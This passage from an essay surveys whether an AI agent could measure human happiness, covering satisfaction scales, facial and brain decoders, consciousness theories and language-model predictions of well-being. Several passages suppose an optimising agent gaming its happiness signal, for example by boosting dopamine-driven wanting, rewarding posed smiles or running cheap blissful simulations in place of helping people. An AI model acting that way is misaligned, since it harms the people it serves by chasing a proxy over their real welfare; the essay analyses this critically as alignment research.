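Bond and Lang showed that rankings can be reversed in principle. Their critics mostly ask how strangely people would have to use the scale for a reversal to happen. A scale is cardinal if equal steps on it stand for equal amounts, as on a thermometer. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close satisfaction scales come to being cardinal, not whether they are cardinal or merely ordered.

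One kind of evidence comes from what people do after they answer. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia over periods of 20 to 34 years. They compared people's satisfaction with their homes, partners, jobs and health in one year with whether they had moved, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital by the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than facts about income, marriage, education and employment combined. The margins were often small. For German house moves, the model with the score accounted for 9.1 per cent of the variation and the model with the facts for 8.9 per cent. The widest margin in favour of the score was for British job changes, at 4.4 per cent against 2.0.

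The scores are clearly not noise. Kaiser and Oswald also found that each extra point of satisfaction went with a roughly equal fall in the chance of leaving, and they took this as a sign that people use the scale in an orderly, nearly linear way. That inference assumes that the chance of leaving also falls nearly linearly with satisfaction itself, and nobody knows whether it does. Suppose four workers have true satisfaction of 1, 2, 4 and 8, answer 1, 2, 3 and 4, and have a 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent chance of quitting. A graph of quitting against answers would be a straight line, even though the answers badly distort the differences in satisfaction between the workers. The study measured satisfaction with particular parts of life, and people may score a job more consistently than a whole life.

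Kaiser and Lepinteur tried to measure the distances more directly. In April 2026 they asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to answer the life-satisfaction question and then to place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, spaced as they had understood them when answering. The numbers started in random positions so that the display wouldn't suggest even spacing. For each person, the researchers calculated

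C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest possible standard deviation of the gaps).

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole line. Among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average was 0.174 after corrections. Other methods gave similar results. For example, when people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then stated it in ordinary units, C was about 0.14. On average, then, people's spacing is mildly uneven. But the sliders depend on introspection, and someone can place the numbers evenly because even spacing looks like the right answer.

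With this benchmark, Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed 73 economics papers containing more than 28,000 estimates. Respacing the scale within plausible limits could reverse the sign of about a quarter of the estimates. Allowing any spacing that kept the answers in order raised the share to about 60 per cent. A researcher can test whether a result is safe from respacing by checking that the effect has the same sign at every cut-off on the scale. In the example with three answers, A has more people than B at low, but B has more people than A at middle or below. The signs differ, so respacing can put either group ahead. If A had fewer people than B at or below every cut-off, A would lead under every spacing.

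These results are more reassuring for a social scientist than for an agent with a budget. A scientist often wants to know whether something helps at all, and most effects keep their sign when the spacing between answers changes slightly. The agent must also know which of two helpful things helps more, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found that relative sizes, such as the effect of unemployment compared with the effect of income, vary a great deal even under plausible spacings. Suppose an agent can fund either jobs that move 100 people from 3 to 5 or cash payments that move 150 people from 7 to 8. With even spacing, the jobs produce the larger gain, 200 points against 150. If the step from 7 to 8 is twice as large as the others, the cash payments produce the larger gain, 300 points against 200. This spacing has a C of only 0.09, about half the average that Kaiser and Lepinteur measured.

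Two people may also mean different things by a 7, which is a separate problem from spacing. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) approached this problem in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* by asking calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. For example, they asked people to rate how dark a circle was on a scale from 0 to 100. If people give the same circle different numbers, they presumably use the scale differently.

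Each of their 3,358 online respondents gave ratings that were close to a straight-line function of the average person's ratings. Two quantities could therefore describe how someone used the scale: a shifter, which moves all their answers up or down, and a stretcher, which spreads them out or squeezes them together. Suppose the average person rates three circles at 20, 50 and 80, and Ana rates them at 35, 50 and 65. Her ratings cover half as much of the scale as the average person's. If she uses the scale the same way when she rates her life, her satisfaction rating of 65 corresponds to an 80 from the average person.

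A handful of circles gives too noisy an estimate of how one person uses the scale, so Benjamin and colleagues corrected statistics about groups instead. The correction barely changed how life satisfaction varied with age, income and other characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. It mattered most for inequality, because the variance of well-being across people fell by more than half once they removed differences in scale use and random error. An agent that used raw answers to decide who was least satisfied would partly be helping people who tend to give low numbers.

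About three-fifths of the differences in scale use appeared across many kinds of question. The rest may be specific to subjects such as life satisfaction, and circles can't reveal them. Researchers try to detect those differences by asking people to rate the life of a briefly described imaginary person, but people may fill in missing details from their own lives. The sample was also not representative. In November 2025, The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) published two very favourable reviews of the method, one of them by Kaiser, and called the evaluation interim because a revised paper was still to come.

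### What makes people more satisfied

An agent that could interpret the satisfaction scale perfectly would still have to know what makes people more satisfied. Economists look for these causes in survey data, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the directions of the reported effects of income and unemployment are fairly robust to respacing the scale. About 95 per cent of the estimates that were significant at the 0.1 per cent level stayed significant at the 5 per cent level under any spacing that kept the order. Estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 were highly vulnerable even to plausible respacing.

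Even a reliable association doesn't show what causes what. Losing a job may make people dissatisfied, but Kaiser and Oswald found that people who are dissatisfied with their jobs are also more likely to leave them. An agent trying to raise satisfaction has to tell these two effects apart. It could look for natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a factory closure changes some people's circumstances and not others'. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that respacing was less likely to reverse results from studies of this kind. The agent could also run a trial that assigns the treatment at random.

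Random assignment solves part of the problem with scales. Both groups start with much the same mixture of reporting functions, so a later difference between them can't come from one group having started with more people who tend to give high scores. But the treatment may change g. Someone who spends a month writing down what she is grateful for may come to feel that a low score would be ungrateful. She may also report the benefit she thinks the researchers expect, because she knows she is in a trial.

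The same doubt applies when an effect fades. People who receive money may get used to it and stop feeling better, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Or they may go on feeling better but need to feel more satisfied than before to answer 8. Benjamin and colleagues warn that such changes in scale use could be mistaken for adaptation. An agent should look for something with a longer-lasting effect than money if the feelings fade, but not if only the answers do, because the money is still making people feel better. Calibration questions before and after the payments would help to separate the two explanations, at least for the general part of scale use.

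Outside trials, the way people use the response scale can hide a cause's effect entirely. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied people who use only a few focal values, such as 0, 5 and 10, instead of the whole scale. Less educated people do this more often, which distorts estimates of the benefits of schooling. This helps explain the long-standing puzzle of why education seems to do little for life satisfaction, or even to lower it, once researchers adjust for income. Researchers have underestimated the effect of income for the same reason. An agent that relied on the published estimates without correcting them would spend too little on schooling and on raising incomes.

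Trials are also small compared with what a powerful agent might do. Richard Easterlin, the economist who described the paradox, thought that people judge their happiness by comparing themselves with those around them. If he was right, giving 1,000 people more money could make them more satisfied partly because their neighbours didn't get any, and giving everyone money would raise satisfaction less. A trial that assigns individuals at random can't detect this. Researchers would have to assign whole towns, and an agent whose actions affected an entire country would have no comparable country to use as a control.

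### What more data could settle

More research could fill many of these gaps. Larger and more representative studies could show how people space the numbers on the scale, how much their use of it changes over the years, and whether effects that seem to fade really do. Longer trials could show which improvements last. Researchers could follow people through the same illness or the same pay rise and compare what they felt at the time with what they later said about it.

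The distances between levels of satisfaction are not identifiable from answers to the same question, however many we collect. If we stretch s in any way that keeps its order, and adjust g to compensate, every answer stays the same. A language model that learned to predict the answers perfectly could not identify the distances from them either. Sliders, circles and records of who quits their job help because they are other kinds of evidence, though each needs its own assumption about how it relates to satisfaction.

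Some of the remaining questions have no factual answer. Even if everyone agreed that the scores 1, 2 and 3 were exactly right, so that groups A and B tied, many people would still prefer B because nobody in it is badly off. Hibbard's later design similarly gave extra credit for raising low ratings. Someone has to decide how much more it matters to help a person at 2 than a person at 8. Someone also has to choose between felt and remembered pain, and decide whether satisfaction counts when an agent produced it by lowering expectations.

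Another decision is where to put the scale's zero, the point below which a life is worse than no life. The average answer doesn't need a zero if the same people are alive whatever the agent does, but an agent that runs hospitals needs one because its choices affect who is there to answer. Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys* reports a pilot survey of 128 people, who on average placed "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" at 5.3 and the point at which they would be indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3. If zero is at 1.3, a treatment that gives a patient ten more years at a satisfaction of 3 is worth (3 − 1.3) × 10 = 17 points. If zero is at 5.3, the same treatment is worth −23 points, and the agent would withhold it from a patient who wants to live. A larger survey would make both averages more precise but wouldn't show which one the agent should use.

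## Reading happiness from faces and brains

An agent might try to avoid the problems with survey answers by measuring happiness without asking people about it. Hibbard wanted his machine to recognise happiness in faces and voices, and neuroscientists now look for it in brain scans. Facial expressions and brain activity change from second to second, so these methods suit felt happiness better than life satisfaction, which is a judgement people may not make until asked.

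### Smiles as evidence

A smile is good evidence of happiness if people usually smile when they are happy and rarely smile when they aren't. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) called these properties reliability and specificity. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, they reviewed the evidence on expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and found that people make the expected faces more often than chance, but not consistently enough to infer an emotion from a face.

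One meta-analysis in the review covered 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected facial expression during 19 per cent of emotional events, and the intensity of the expression correlated at 0.32 with measures of the emotion. Even very happy people often don't show a Duchenne smile, the supposedly sincere kind that raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 fighters smiled this way in one study and 25 of 119 in the other. Whether the fighters were interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than how happy they said they were.

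Less is known about specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion. Suppose Ana is happy 60 per cent of the time, and smiles during 20 per cent of her happy moments and 5 per cent of her other moments. When she smiles, the probability that she is happy is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.02), or about 86 per cent. When she doesn't, it is still about 56 per cent, so most of the time her face is weak evidence of whether she is happy. If she then takes a job in a shop and starts smiling during 20 per cent of her unhappy moments too, a smile leaves the probability at the original 60 per cent.

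Psychologists still dispute how weak the link between emotions and facial expressions is. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found an average effect of only 0.13 in studies that measured full expressions. A published comment, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues that the same data show a substantial association, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. Both may be right, because an effect can be large by the standards of social psychology and still be too small to show what one person feels. A correlation of 0.32, for example, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

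Other psychologists think this research looked for too few signals. The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a summary of the review and a companion article, describes the argument by Alan Cowen and colleagues that people express more than 20 emotions through face, voice and body together, in ways that vary with culture and situation. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* gives them some support. It studied how people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 videos, and found that average facial responses to a video predicted the average experience very accurately. Individual responses varied a great deal, partly because people felt different things. A cinema owner could therefore use cameras to find out which films audiences enjoy, but would learn much less about whether a particular viewer enjoyed one.

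Accurate averages might be enough for an agent whose only objective is high average happiness. But the averages were accurate for viewers who had no reason to smile on purpose, and an agent that rewarded smiling would give people that reason.

Recognisers are also usually trained on posed faces, and Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) criticise the field's reliance on them in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*. Barrett and colleagues found that people posing an emotion match the stereotypical expression more closely than people feeling it. Engineers who train a recogniser on posed photographs are therefore fitting it to what people believe happiness looks like. Even professional actors vary in how they pose emotions. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors responding to detailed scenarios portrayed only 3 of 13 emotions,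 including happiness, with moderate reliability and specificity.

### Wanting and liking

Brain activity is harder to fake than a smile, but an agent could still misread it. In the 1980s, an agent looking for pleasure in the brain would probably have measured dopamine, which most researchers then thought produced the pleasure of food, drugs and sex. In their review *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge recall that they believed this too. But the idea fitted addiction badly, because repeated drug use can sensitise the dopamine system, making it respond more strongly to the drug. If dopamine caused pleasure, addicts would enjoy each dose more and could manage with less, but nobody thinks this happens in addiction.

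Berridge changed his mind because of experiments that measured pleasure without relying on what an animal chooses. An experimenter puts a taste directly into a rat's mouth and records its facial reactions, such as licking its lips at sweetness or gaping at bitterness. Human infants and other primates share many of these reactions. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that the method matters because an animal that eats very little may either dislike the food or lack the motivation to approach it. When researchers destroy an animal's dopamine system with a toxin, or block its dopamine receptors with drugs, the animal changes how much it chooses to eat, but its facial reactions to the taste apparently stay much the same.

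Berridge therefore separates wanting, the motivation to get something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. Wanting depends on the large dopamine system. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the circuit for liking as small and fragile, with a few "hedonic hotspots" that can amplify pleasure. Researchers find hotspots by, for example, injecting a drug into a tiny area of a rat's brain and checking whether sugar then produces a stronger facial reaction. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* lists several, including parts of the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, two structures deep in the brain. Opioids, whether injected or made by the brain, can increase liking there. *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors*, which combined two kinds of brain scan, provides related evidence in people.

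Suppose an agent can measure only how much a man wants something. It can offer him an hour with a slot machine, which he wants 9 out of 10 but will like only 3 out of 10, or dinner with friends, which he wants 5 out of 10 but will like 8 out of 10. It will choose the slot machine. If it can also sensitise his dopamine system, it can make him want the slot machine even more without making him enjoy it more. On Berridge's account, a dopamine drip like the one Loosemore discussed would mainly make people want things.

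The error would be hard to notice in ordinary data, because people usually like what they want. Optimisation makes it worse, because an agent trying to raise a signal that mixes wanting and liking would probably find it easier to raise the wanting. The wanting system is larger and more robust than the liking system, which Berridge suggests is one reason why intense desires are more common than intense pleasures.

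### Training a decoder on ratings

A brain decoder is a statistical model that estimates a mental state from brain activity. To build one, researchers scan people while they experience something emotional, such as a film, and collect ratings of how it feels from moment to moment. They fit a model that predicts the ratings from the scans, then test it on new people and films.

In *Dynamic brain connectivity predicts emotional arousal during naturalistic movie-watching*, Ke, Song and colleagues (2025) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of 16 people watching an episode of the detective series *Sherlock* and 35 watching one of the sports drama *Friday Night Lights*. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Another 120 people watched one of the episodes and continuously rated either their arousal (how activated they felt) or their valence (how positive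 or negative they felt).

The researchers divided the brain into 122 regions, which makes 122 × 121 / 2 = 7,381 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how closely activity in the two regions rose and fell together over windows of about 45 seconds. They kept the pairs whose connection tracked the ratings and fitted the decoder to those. These are the correlations between its predictions and the average ratings:

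| Test | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| New person, same *Sherlock* episode | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| New person, same *Friday Night Lights* episode | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Trained on *Sherlock*, tested on *Friday Night Lights* | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Trained on *Friday Night Lights*, tested on *Sherlock* | 0.20 | −0.02 |

The valence correlations of about 0.5 were no better than chance. Decoders that Ke and colleagues trained on scrambled ratings also scored about 0.5 on new viewers of the same episode. All the viewers see the same scenes at the same moments, so a decoder can score well by picking up features of the scenes. If Sherlock Holmes tends to appear at exciting moments, for instance, the decoder may detect Holmes instead of excitement. Ruling this out requires a test on a different film.

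The arousal decoder passed that test. When trained on both episodes, it also predicted arousal in two further films, with correlations of about 0.23 for individual viewers. Averaging its predictions over all the viewers of a film raised the correlations to 0.65 and 0.58. The valence decoder did not generalize even when trained on both episodes.

This is the reverse of what an agent that wants people to be happy needs, since arousal is high in both excitement and anger. *A neurofunctional signature of affective arousal generalizes across valence domains* reports another arousal decoder, developed and validated with 96 people, that works for both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The University of Hong Kong mentions "emotionally intelligent AI systems" as a possible application in a statement about the research, but a system that tracked only arousal could not tell whether it had delighted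 or frightened someone.

Other methods do detect valence in the brain. A preprint, *Decoding of arousal and valence from fMRI data obtained during emotion inductions*, reports decoding both dimensions in 132 people, using the amount of activity across the brain instead of the connections between regions. Its 300 stimuli were film clips and written scenarios, and the decoders did worse on the scenarios. *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors* decoded how pleasant people found smells. In two of the brain regions examined, the predictions were more accurate for unpleasant smells than for pleasant ones. An agent that relied on those regions would get more accurate feedback about removing bad smells than about adding good ones.

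Decoders seem to transfer more easily to new people than to new situations. *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* trained a decoder of negative experience on 59 people, and it worked well on 33 others who did a similar task. In *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature*, Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues (2026) tested an established decoder of negative feeling on a different task, reappraisal, in which people looked at upsetting pictures and then tried to think about them in a less upsetting way. The decoder's output rose by 0.69 standard deviations when people looked at the pictures, as it should have. When they reappraised, it should have fallen, but it rose by a further 0.15.

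An agent that trusted this decoder might conclude that teaching people to see bad events differently makes them feel worse. The decoder may have responded to the effort of reappraising. Or people who have just tried to feel better may exaggerate how well it worked, which would make the decoder more accurate than their ratings. Comparing the decoder with the ratings again can't show which explanation is right.

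Comparing one person's brain with another's is also difficult. Sicorello and colleagues found that people whose amygdala (a region involved in emotion) responded strongly during reappraisal tended to respond strongly throughout the brain. In two large studies of reactions to negative pictures, differences between people accounted for 7 to 8 per cent of the variation in ratings but about 60 per cent of the variation in amygdala responses. Blood vessels and scanners affect the size of the signal, so a bigger response doesn't necessarily mean a stronger feeling. The agent would have to correct for these effects, in much the same way that Benjamin and colleagues corrected for some people spreading their survey answers more widely than others.

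A decoder also inherits the limits of the ratings used to train it. Let h be how happy someone feels, r her rating and b her brain activity. Researchers typically choose the decoder f that minimises the total squared error,

Σ(f(b) − r)².

With unlimited data, the best f is E[r | b], the average rating that goes with that brain activity. The agent needs E[h | b], the average happiness that goes with it. The two are equal if the ratings differ from the feelings only by random errors that average out, and a decoder can then be more accurate than the individual ratings it was trained on. But if everyone who feels a 4 politely says 6, the decoder will learn to output 6 for brains in that state, and more scans will only bring its output closer to 6.

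Sometimes the ratings don't come from the people in the scanner. Ke and colleagues used ratings from other viewers, so their decoder predicts what a typical viewer would report. *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions* scanned 20 people as they looked at 60 pictures, and trained its model to predict the pictures' standard ratings. If one participant was terrified by a picture that most people find charming, the model would still have been trained to predict a pleasant rating from her brain activity.

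### Which brain activity comes with feeling

Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means a reaction in the brain and face, which might occur without conscious pleasure. An agent whose objective is for people to feel happy has to tell whether a reaction comes with a feeling. That requires a theory of consciousness, and scientists have several incompatible ones.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), from the project known as the Cogitate Consortium, tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network, in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important. According to integrated information theory, consciousness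 is a network's intrinsic power to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters think the network with the most phi is probably at the back of the brain.

Supporters of both theories helped design the study and agreed in advance which results would count against each. Neutral teams then collected and analysed data from 256 people. Of these, 120 had fMRI, 102 had magnetoencephalography (which records the brain's magnetic fields), and 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls. The participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and watched for a few targets.

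| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | At the back, as predicted | At the front, the researchers could decode a face from an object but mostly not which way a face pointed |
| How does the activity last? | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, as predicted, but information about which way a face pointed soon faded | The front responded when a picture appeared but not, as predicted, when it disappeared |
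| Which regions synchronise? | The predicted lasting link within the back of the brain did not appear | A brief link between front and back appeared with one measure but not with the one chosen in advance |

None of the 655 electrodes in prefrontal areas showed the predicted response at both the start and the end of a picture, although the same analysis found that pattern in 10 electrodes elsewhere. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture.

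Neither theory has been ruled out. Each has an abstract core, such as broadcasting or phi, and a claim about where in the brain to find it. Ferrante and colleagues could test only the claims about location, and they acknowledge that theorists could change those claims and keep the core. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that the consortium declined to give a verdict and that workspace theorists have published their own reading of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice.

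The study's design also limits what an agent could learn from it about happiness. The participants were awake and could see every picture clearly, so the researchers compared one conscious experience with another rather than consciousness with its absence. The experiences were of shapes and faces, and participants did not have to feel pleased about them.

### Altered and artificial brains

Both theories imply that someone who is awake and laughing with friends is conscious. A doctor can usually treat her without choosing between them, but an agent that could alter brains or build new ones would have to choose.

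Suppose the system silences a woman's prefrontal cortex and keeps the back of her brain in whatever state accompanies delight. Given each theory's claims about where in the brain consciousness arises, she feels delight according to integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness doesn't require the prefrontal cortex, and nothing according to workspace theory. In either case, she can't report what she feels. Or suppose the system runs a detailed simulation of her whole brain on an ordinary computer. The simulation broadcasts information just as her brain does, so a workspace theorist has reason to call it conscious. Integrated information theorists generally deny this, because they think consciousness depends on physical structure, and the computer's is very different from a brain's.

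The simulation would say that it was happy whichever theory was right. Let T₁ and T₂ be the two theories and x anything that the simulation says or does. By Bayes' rule,

P(T₁ | x) / P(T₂ | x) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(x | T₁) / P(x | T₂)].

The theories predict the same behaviour, so the last fraction is 1 and observing that behaviour does not change the odds. We therefore cannot determine from the simulation's behaviour whether it feels anything. Experiments on human brains could still make one theory more plausible in general, but applying the result to the simulation would mean extending it to a kind of system that no experiment had covered.

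A strong optimiser would tend to favour cases like these because they may take few resources to produce. Suppose it can either make 1,000 people happy or run a million blissful simulations. Its choice depends on how likely it thinks the simulations are to feel anything, and no observation of them can improve that estimate. If it puts the chance at 1 per cent, it expects 10,000 happy minds and runs the simulations, but if it puts the chance at one in 10,000, it expects only 100 and helps the people.

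Functionalists reply that there is no such gap. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. Pain, for example, is whatever state damage tends to cause and makes the system protect itself, complain and avoid the same thing in future. They conclude that if we knew everything about how the simulation's happiness arose and what it did, there would be no further fact about whether it was real, just as a surgeon who knew everything an artificial heart did would already know whether it really pumped blood.

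A thought experiment supports part of this reply. Surgeons replace Ana's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so her behaviour never changes. If her happiness faded during the process, she would still sincerely say that she was happy, and she would be wrong about her own present feelings even though her memory and reasoning were intact. The philosopher David Chalmers, who co-wrote the Cogitate paper, finds this so implausible that he thinks anything with the right functional organisation also has the feelings. But he doesn't think the organisation explains the feelings, so he still asks why they go together. A defender of integrated information theory can answer that the chips might change the brain's causal structure even if they sent the same signals, and that sincere reports are only more behaviour.

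An agent has to learn different things depending on which of these views is correct. If integrated information theory is correct, the agent has to study the physical structure of the hardware and calculate its phi, which is impractical for anything as large as a brain. This knowledge would be goal-specific, because agents with most other goals could predict the simulation well from its program. If functionalism is correct, the agent needs to know how the system works, and a good world model would contain much of that anyway. If Chalmers is right, the agent needs much the same knowledge, plus confidence in the law that ties feelings to organisation.

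Even under functionalism, someone has to say which functions matter and in how much detail. Yudkowsky's tiny program with an enormous "happiness" counter performs almost none of the functions of human happiness, while a full simulation of a brain performs nearly all of them. An agent trying to make a happy mind with the fewest resources would explore the programs in between, such as one that broadcasts information and pursues rewards but has no body, no memory of yesterday and nothing it could lose. Functionalists could know exactly how that program works and still disagree about whether it was happy.

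## Language models that predict how people feel and answer

An agent that studied people only to achieve other goals might still learn a lot about their feelings. Language models provide a test of this, because developers first train them to continue text of every kind, and nobody chooses that text to teach the psychology of happiness. If such a model can predict how satisfied people are and what would make them more satisfied, then much of the knowledge a happiness maximiser needs comes from general training and isn't specific to its goal.

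Researchers can score a model only against what people say or choose, so the test has the same limits as satisfaction scales. The test also covers several abilities, and a model may have one without the others. It may, for example, predict a population's average answer well without predicting how individuals' answers differ, and neither ability guarantees that the model can predict how people will respond to a deliberate change in their circumstances.

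### Emotional meaning in text

Language models learn something about emotion from text. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, compared the word associations of people and models. In a word-association test, someone sees a word such as "funeral" and gives the first words that come to mind. Researchers can treat two words as similar if they bring up similar associations. Zhang and Ma used these similarities to predict how other people had rated words for valence, arousal, dominance (how much control a word suggests) and concreteness. The models' associations predicted all four ratings to some degree, but human associations predicted each one better. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which are small and old by 2026 standards.

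The emotional tone of a word is a fact about language, so a model can learn that "funeral" is an unpleasant word and still mispredict the feelings of a widow who is mostly relieved.

Looking inside a model would not remove this difficulty. If researchers found a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger whenever the text describes a happy person, designers could try to make that pattern the target of a goal. But researchers would have to check the pattern against written descriptions of people, so it could inherit any consistent errors in those descriptions, as a brain decoder does from its ratings.

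### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict people's life satisfaction from descriptions of their circumstances. They used data on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries, interviewed for the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. Each description gave facts such as the person's age, education, job, health, income, country and sense of freedom, and four models predicted the person's answer on a scale from 0 to 10. They also fitted an ordinary regression, which predicts satisfaction from a weighted sum of the same facts, to 80 per cent of the people and tested it on the rest.

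The regression's average error was 1.37 points. The language models' average errors ranged from 1.57 points, for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, to 1.80, for Gemma 3 27B, with Claude 3.5 Haiku in between.

The regression had an advantage because it had learned from about 51,000 people's answers to the same question it had to predict, while nobody had fitted the language models to the survey. The difference of 0.2 points or more is therefore better read as a rough measure of what purpose-built data adds to general training. The language models were also small or mid-sized ones from 2024 and early 2025, so their errors don't show what the best models can do now. The regression itself was poor at predicting individual people's answers. Its typical error is more than three times the 0.4 points that the researchers give as the approximate effect of losing a job or getting married, though some of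 that error is unavoidable because people give different answers on different days.

The models were worst at predicting the answers of dissatisfied people, whom an agent trying to relieve misery would most need to find. They gave too little weight to income and people's sense of freedom, and too much to unemployment and poor health. Three of the four also predicted that education would strongly raise satisfaction, but the survey showed little effect once other circumstances were equal. This error may be smaller than it looks, because Barrington-Leigh's work on focal values suggests that surveys understate the benefits of education.

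Differences between countries almost disappeared from the predictions. After the researchers adjusted for people's circumstances, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 point above it. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than their circumstances suggested, and people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe were much less satisfied. The models mostly placed countries within half a point of the United States, even though each description named the country. Some of the real differences may come from how people in different countries use the scale, but the models' task was to predict people's answers, so accurate predictions would have included those differences too.

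The models also predicted that satisfaction rises with income at nearly the same rate everywhere, when it actually rises more steeply in poorer countries. An agent that relied on these predictions to divide a budget between countries would send too little money to the poorer ones, where extra income is associated with the largest gains in satisfaction. Errors were generally larger in countries with less internet access. This fits the researchers' explanation that the training text came mostly from richer countries, but countries with less internet access also differ from the others in many other ways.

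Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried to correct the problem by telling Claude that life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa. Its predictions for the region improved but remained too high. Its predictions also changed for regions the correction did not cover, including Latin America.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that researchers instruct to answer as one particular person would, using a record of what that person has said before. Companies already sell access to these simulated respondents. An agent could use twins to learn how people would react to a plan without asking them or trying it on them.

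In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared people's answers with those of their digital twins in 19 preregistered studies. The 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking, preferences and circumstances. To create each twin, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the person's earlier answers and had it answer the new studies' questions. The 164 outcomes ranged from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation.

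They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated the correlation for each question, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
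|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with the full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record improved accuracy by only 0.002 over the demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. It improved the correlation more, but only to 0.197, which is still weak. If answers follow a bell curve, comparing two people's twins would correctly identify which person gave the higher answer about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help.

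Twins were more useful for predicting averages. Across the 164 outcomes, the average twin answer differed from the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers roughly estimated that this is as accurate as asking ten people. For an agent with no survey data, this is a cheap and valuable first guess, but a survey of a few hundred people would be far better.

An earlier study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues seems to contradict the poor results for individuals. They built simulated respondents from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans and reported a relative accuracy of 85 per cent on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Relative accuracy is the simulation's accuracy divided by how accurately people reproduce their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers and the simulation gets 68 per cent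 right, its relative accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80, or 85 per cent.

Both results can be true, because a forecaster can achieve high accuracy by predicting the most common answer for everyone. If 80 out of 100 people answer 4, always predicting 4 is right 80 per cent of the time. If people repeat 90 per cent of their own answers when asked again, the forecaster's relative accuracy is 80/90, or 89 per cent. But it can't identify the 20 people who answer differently.

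In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) predicted each person's answer to a question by averaging other people's answers to it. This rule was more accurate than the language models in all four datasets, including the one from Peng and colleagues, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison was unfair to the models, which didn't have other people's answers to the same question. But the rule uses no information about the individual, so a high accuracy score doesn't require any.

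### What makes one person different

To find out what the twins were missing, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into parts:

answer = m + a + b + e.

Here m is the average answer to the question, a is the person's general tendency to answer above or below average, b is their lasting difference from other people on this particular question, and e is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. Suppose people rate how much noise at work bothers them. The average rating is 5 (m = 5), and Ana's is 8. Perhaps she gives slightly high answers to everything (a = 0.5), particularly hates noise (b = 2), and had a headache that day (e = 0.5).

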